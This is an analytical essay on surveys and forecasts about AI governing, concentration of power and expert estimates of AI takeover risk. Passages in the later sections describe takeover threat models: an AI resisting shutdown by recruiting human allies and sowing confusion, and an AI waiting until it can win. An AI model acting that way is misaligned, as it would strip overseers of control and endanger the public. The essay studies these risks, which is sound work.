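In 2019 IE University, in Spain, polled people in eight European countries and reported that one in four would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 poll, 51% of respondents in Europe supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. Headlines described something more drastic, including IE University's own *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* and The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*. Under the proposal in the poll, if the algorithm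 held a tenth of the seats, the human members could still outvote it every time.

The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries. If the researchers divided the sample equally, each country had about 250 respondents, and each national figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of respondents in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed the idea. Given the margin of error, the British were clearly opposed, but the Dutch and Germans may have been evenly split. Mobiinside, a Korean trade site, reports 66% support in Spain and about 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were opposed.

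Over 60% of Europeans aged 25–34 liked the idea, while most of those over 55 did not. In 2021 hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot, so respondents had to imagine the algorithm they were judging. Some may mainly have been giving their opinion of their politicians.

### Advice, decisions and rule

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs online surveys called Global Dialogues. In one 2025 round, with 1,052 people in 68 countries, 58% said they trusted their AI chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said this of elected officials. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* claims from this that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives, which doesn't follow, because some people may trust both. On those two figures alone, the share who trust their chatbot but not their officials could be from 30% to 58%.

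Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) says the comparison is between unlike things. Chatbots help with tasks such as writing cover letters, but they don't make decisions such as raising taxes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trusted the companies that make chatbots less than the chatbots themselves. An AI that asked for authority might therefore lose some of this trust once people remembered who owned it.

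A minority of those surveyed expected AI to make better decisions for them than their governments do, though the same article gives the impression that people in general expect this. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38% agreement in the 2025 round. Agreement was 36.6% in the project's ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

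In that ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project also asked what people would want an AI to do when their community had a decision to make:

| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Apply existing rules to get a quick answer, instead of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| Represent their arguments | 26.6% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
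| Attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| Decide on their behalf | 3.7% |

The first and last rows are answers to one question about how people would most like community decisions handled. The other rows come from separate questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but support clearly falls as the AI gains authority.

The researchers then asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Of all the poll results, this one bears most directly on whether superior intelligence would make AI rule legitimate, and for about two-thirds of these people it would not. Many agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected, an objection that greater accuracy would not address.

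The participants were paid survey-takers from the website Prolific, and 67% were under 35. According to the project, they don't represent any nation's population. Younger Europeans were the most supportive of algorithms in parliament, so a sample with more older people would probably have rejected AI rule by a larger margin.

Governments are most likely to adopt an arrangement between advice and rule, in which an AI proposes and a human approves. In 2020 the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment on this, in which 572 people in Germany judged different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Participants saw politicians working with an AI as about as legitimate as politicians alone, both in how they reached decisions and in the results they would get. They thought the existing system gave citizens the most say, and they tended to see an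 AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

So a human signature may be enough to make a decision acceptable even if an AI did most of the work. The experiment didn't test whether people would still accept this if they learned that the politicians approved everything the AI proposed. If they would, an AI could exercise a good deal of institutional control without anyone having to accept it as a ruler.

Procedure can also make an unwelcome decision easier to accept. In a randomised experiment, 181 people saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored an interactive display of other people's experiences judged the decisions more legitimate than those who didn't, though the decision-maker was no more intelligent.

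### Answering a pollster and obeying a ruler

Asked about community decisions, only 8.4% of participants wanted a human to decide on their behalf. Yet nearly all of them live under laws that other people made for them, and presumably obey most of those laws. Most people in the 2025 round also didn't trust their elected officials to act in their interests, but those officials still govern. The 3.7% who would choose an AI is therefore a poor estimate of how many would comply with one. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should never make the rules may still pay a tax that an AI designed, because the tax office sends the bill and the neighbours are paying theirs.

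Support expressed in surveys is just as unreliable. Spaniards risk nothing by telling a survey they favor an algorithm in parliament, and their answer doesn't commit them to defying a court on its behalf. In the petition experiments described earlier, how much a conversation changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to whether they signed.

These polls also sampled the general public, but a ruler most needs the obedience of soldiers, police and officials. A poll of army officers would be more useful, although publishing it might change whom the officers would obey, as a broadcast can during a coup.

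People can also reject AI rule only if they know it is happening. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, raised this problem in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, someone in the street might not know whether the trouble came from the AI, from a government abusing AI or from a technology company. Even if 65.8% of the public opposed AI rule in principle, they could then disagree about whom to resist.

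### Forecasts of a few people taking control

In the LessWrong essay *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second assumption excludes an AI that takes power for itself, so the estimate covers only people using AI. Someone who gave each assumption an independent 50% chance would put the overall risk at about 6%.

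Torges counts a group as being in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. Only one group can be in that position, so Torges adds up the chances of the different routes, using the middle of each range. Routes involving a head of government make up most of the total. In the two likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government come to about 8%, mainly because their own government could stop them.

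Every leader in these scenarios would have an obedient superintelligence, so their chances differ because of other things, such as whether they already control an army or would have to overcome one. Torges evidently thinks holding office would still matter a great deal after superior intelligence arrives.

However, this is a personal judgement. Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The range for an autocracy overtaking the democracies is wide, at 2–10%. Nearly every route also depends on whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. Torges puts the chance of that at about 70% but is fairly uncertain. If the right figure were 35%, the total would fall to roughly 12%.

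Other forecasters have considered a less extreme concentration of power. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, Germany and India, would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected little change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies.

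The experts who expected more backsliding argued that rapid progress would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Those tools help whoever already runs the police. A country could become authoritarian this way without a superintelligence and without anyone gaining permanent control of the future.

### What researchers expect from AI itself

The best-known figures on AI itself come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In one version of the question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and some very high ones raised the mean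 above the median.

These figures don't measure how hard the researchers thought it would be for an AI to take over a government. A forecast of AI takeover combines at least the chance that a sufficiently able AI exists, the chance that it wants control, and the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A researcher who put these at 50%, 20% and 50% would answer 5%, and so would one who put them at 100%, 5% and 100%, although the first thinks human institutions have an even chance of stopping the AI and the second thinks they have none. The question also covers extinction by other means, such as a terrorist releasing an AI-designed plague.

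Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the survey's wording promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. The objection has some merit, since people asked for a probability may hesitate to answer zero. Results also depend on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a similar question before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event, and the question was also worded slightly differently.

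Few AI researchers, however, mention existential risk when asked an open-ended question about what worries them most about AI. A team at University College London put that question to more than 4,000 of them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. Concentration of power came up in 3.9% of answers, slightly more often than extinction or rogue AI.

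Karanam treats this as a corrective to talk of extinction, but the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The answers are also rather old, since the survey took place in summer 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That suggests concern has grown, though respondents could favour a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks.

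People who work in national security are closer to the forces that an AI would have to win over or defeat. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, most expected AI with broadly human abilities within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. They were also very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though "outside human control" could mean anything from a drone that picks its own route to a system nobody can shut down.

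### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

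In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen as the danger grew. Some expected smaller disasters to alarm governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

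That argument depends on early failures being visible and governments having time to respond. It works well for accidents in power grids but less well for an AI that waits until it is strong enough to win, although Vaid's agents and the models that broke into Hugging Face did not wait like that. The panel's figures also count deaths rather than control, so they would not include an AI that seized every government but kept everybody alive.

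An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups' estimates were much closer for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI could do such damage, and fewer sceptics than one might expect thought that people would stay safely in charge for ever.

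Christiano expects things to move much faster. In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He gave maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and said that if developers went ahead at full speed, the takeover risk would be significantly more than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, those figures imply a chance of more than

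0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 30%

that a superintelligence built within the year would also take over within it. He evidently doesn't expect armies and ministries to hold it up for long.

He thinks people would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them, even if developers had trained them entirely inside a data centre. He also fears that AI companies couldn't safely pause at the dangerous moment, because their security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing the model and racing ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence that superintelligence may come soon, but much weaker evidence that a colonel would obey it, so the rest of his argument has to support that claim.

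Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said companies should pause work on their training algorithms, and admitted that this view isn't widely held. He knows the technology unusually well, having led alignment research at OpenAI and safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His forecast of what AI will be able to do should therefore be more reliable than his forecast of how governments would respond.

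*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Almost all of them chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Reasoning for longer barely changed their estimates but made the models less certain. The models learned from human writing, including that of the forecasters and critics quoted here, so their similar answers are not independent opinions.
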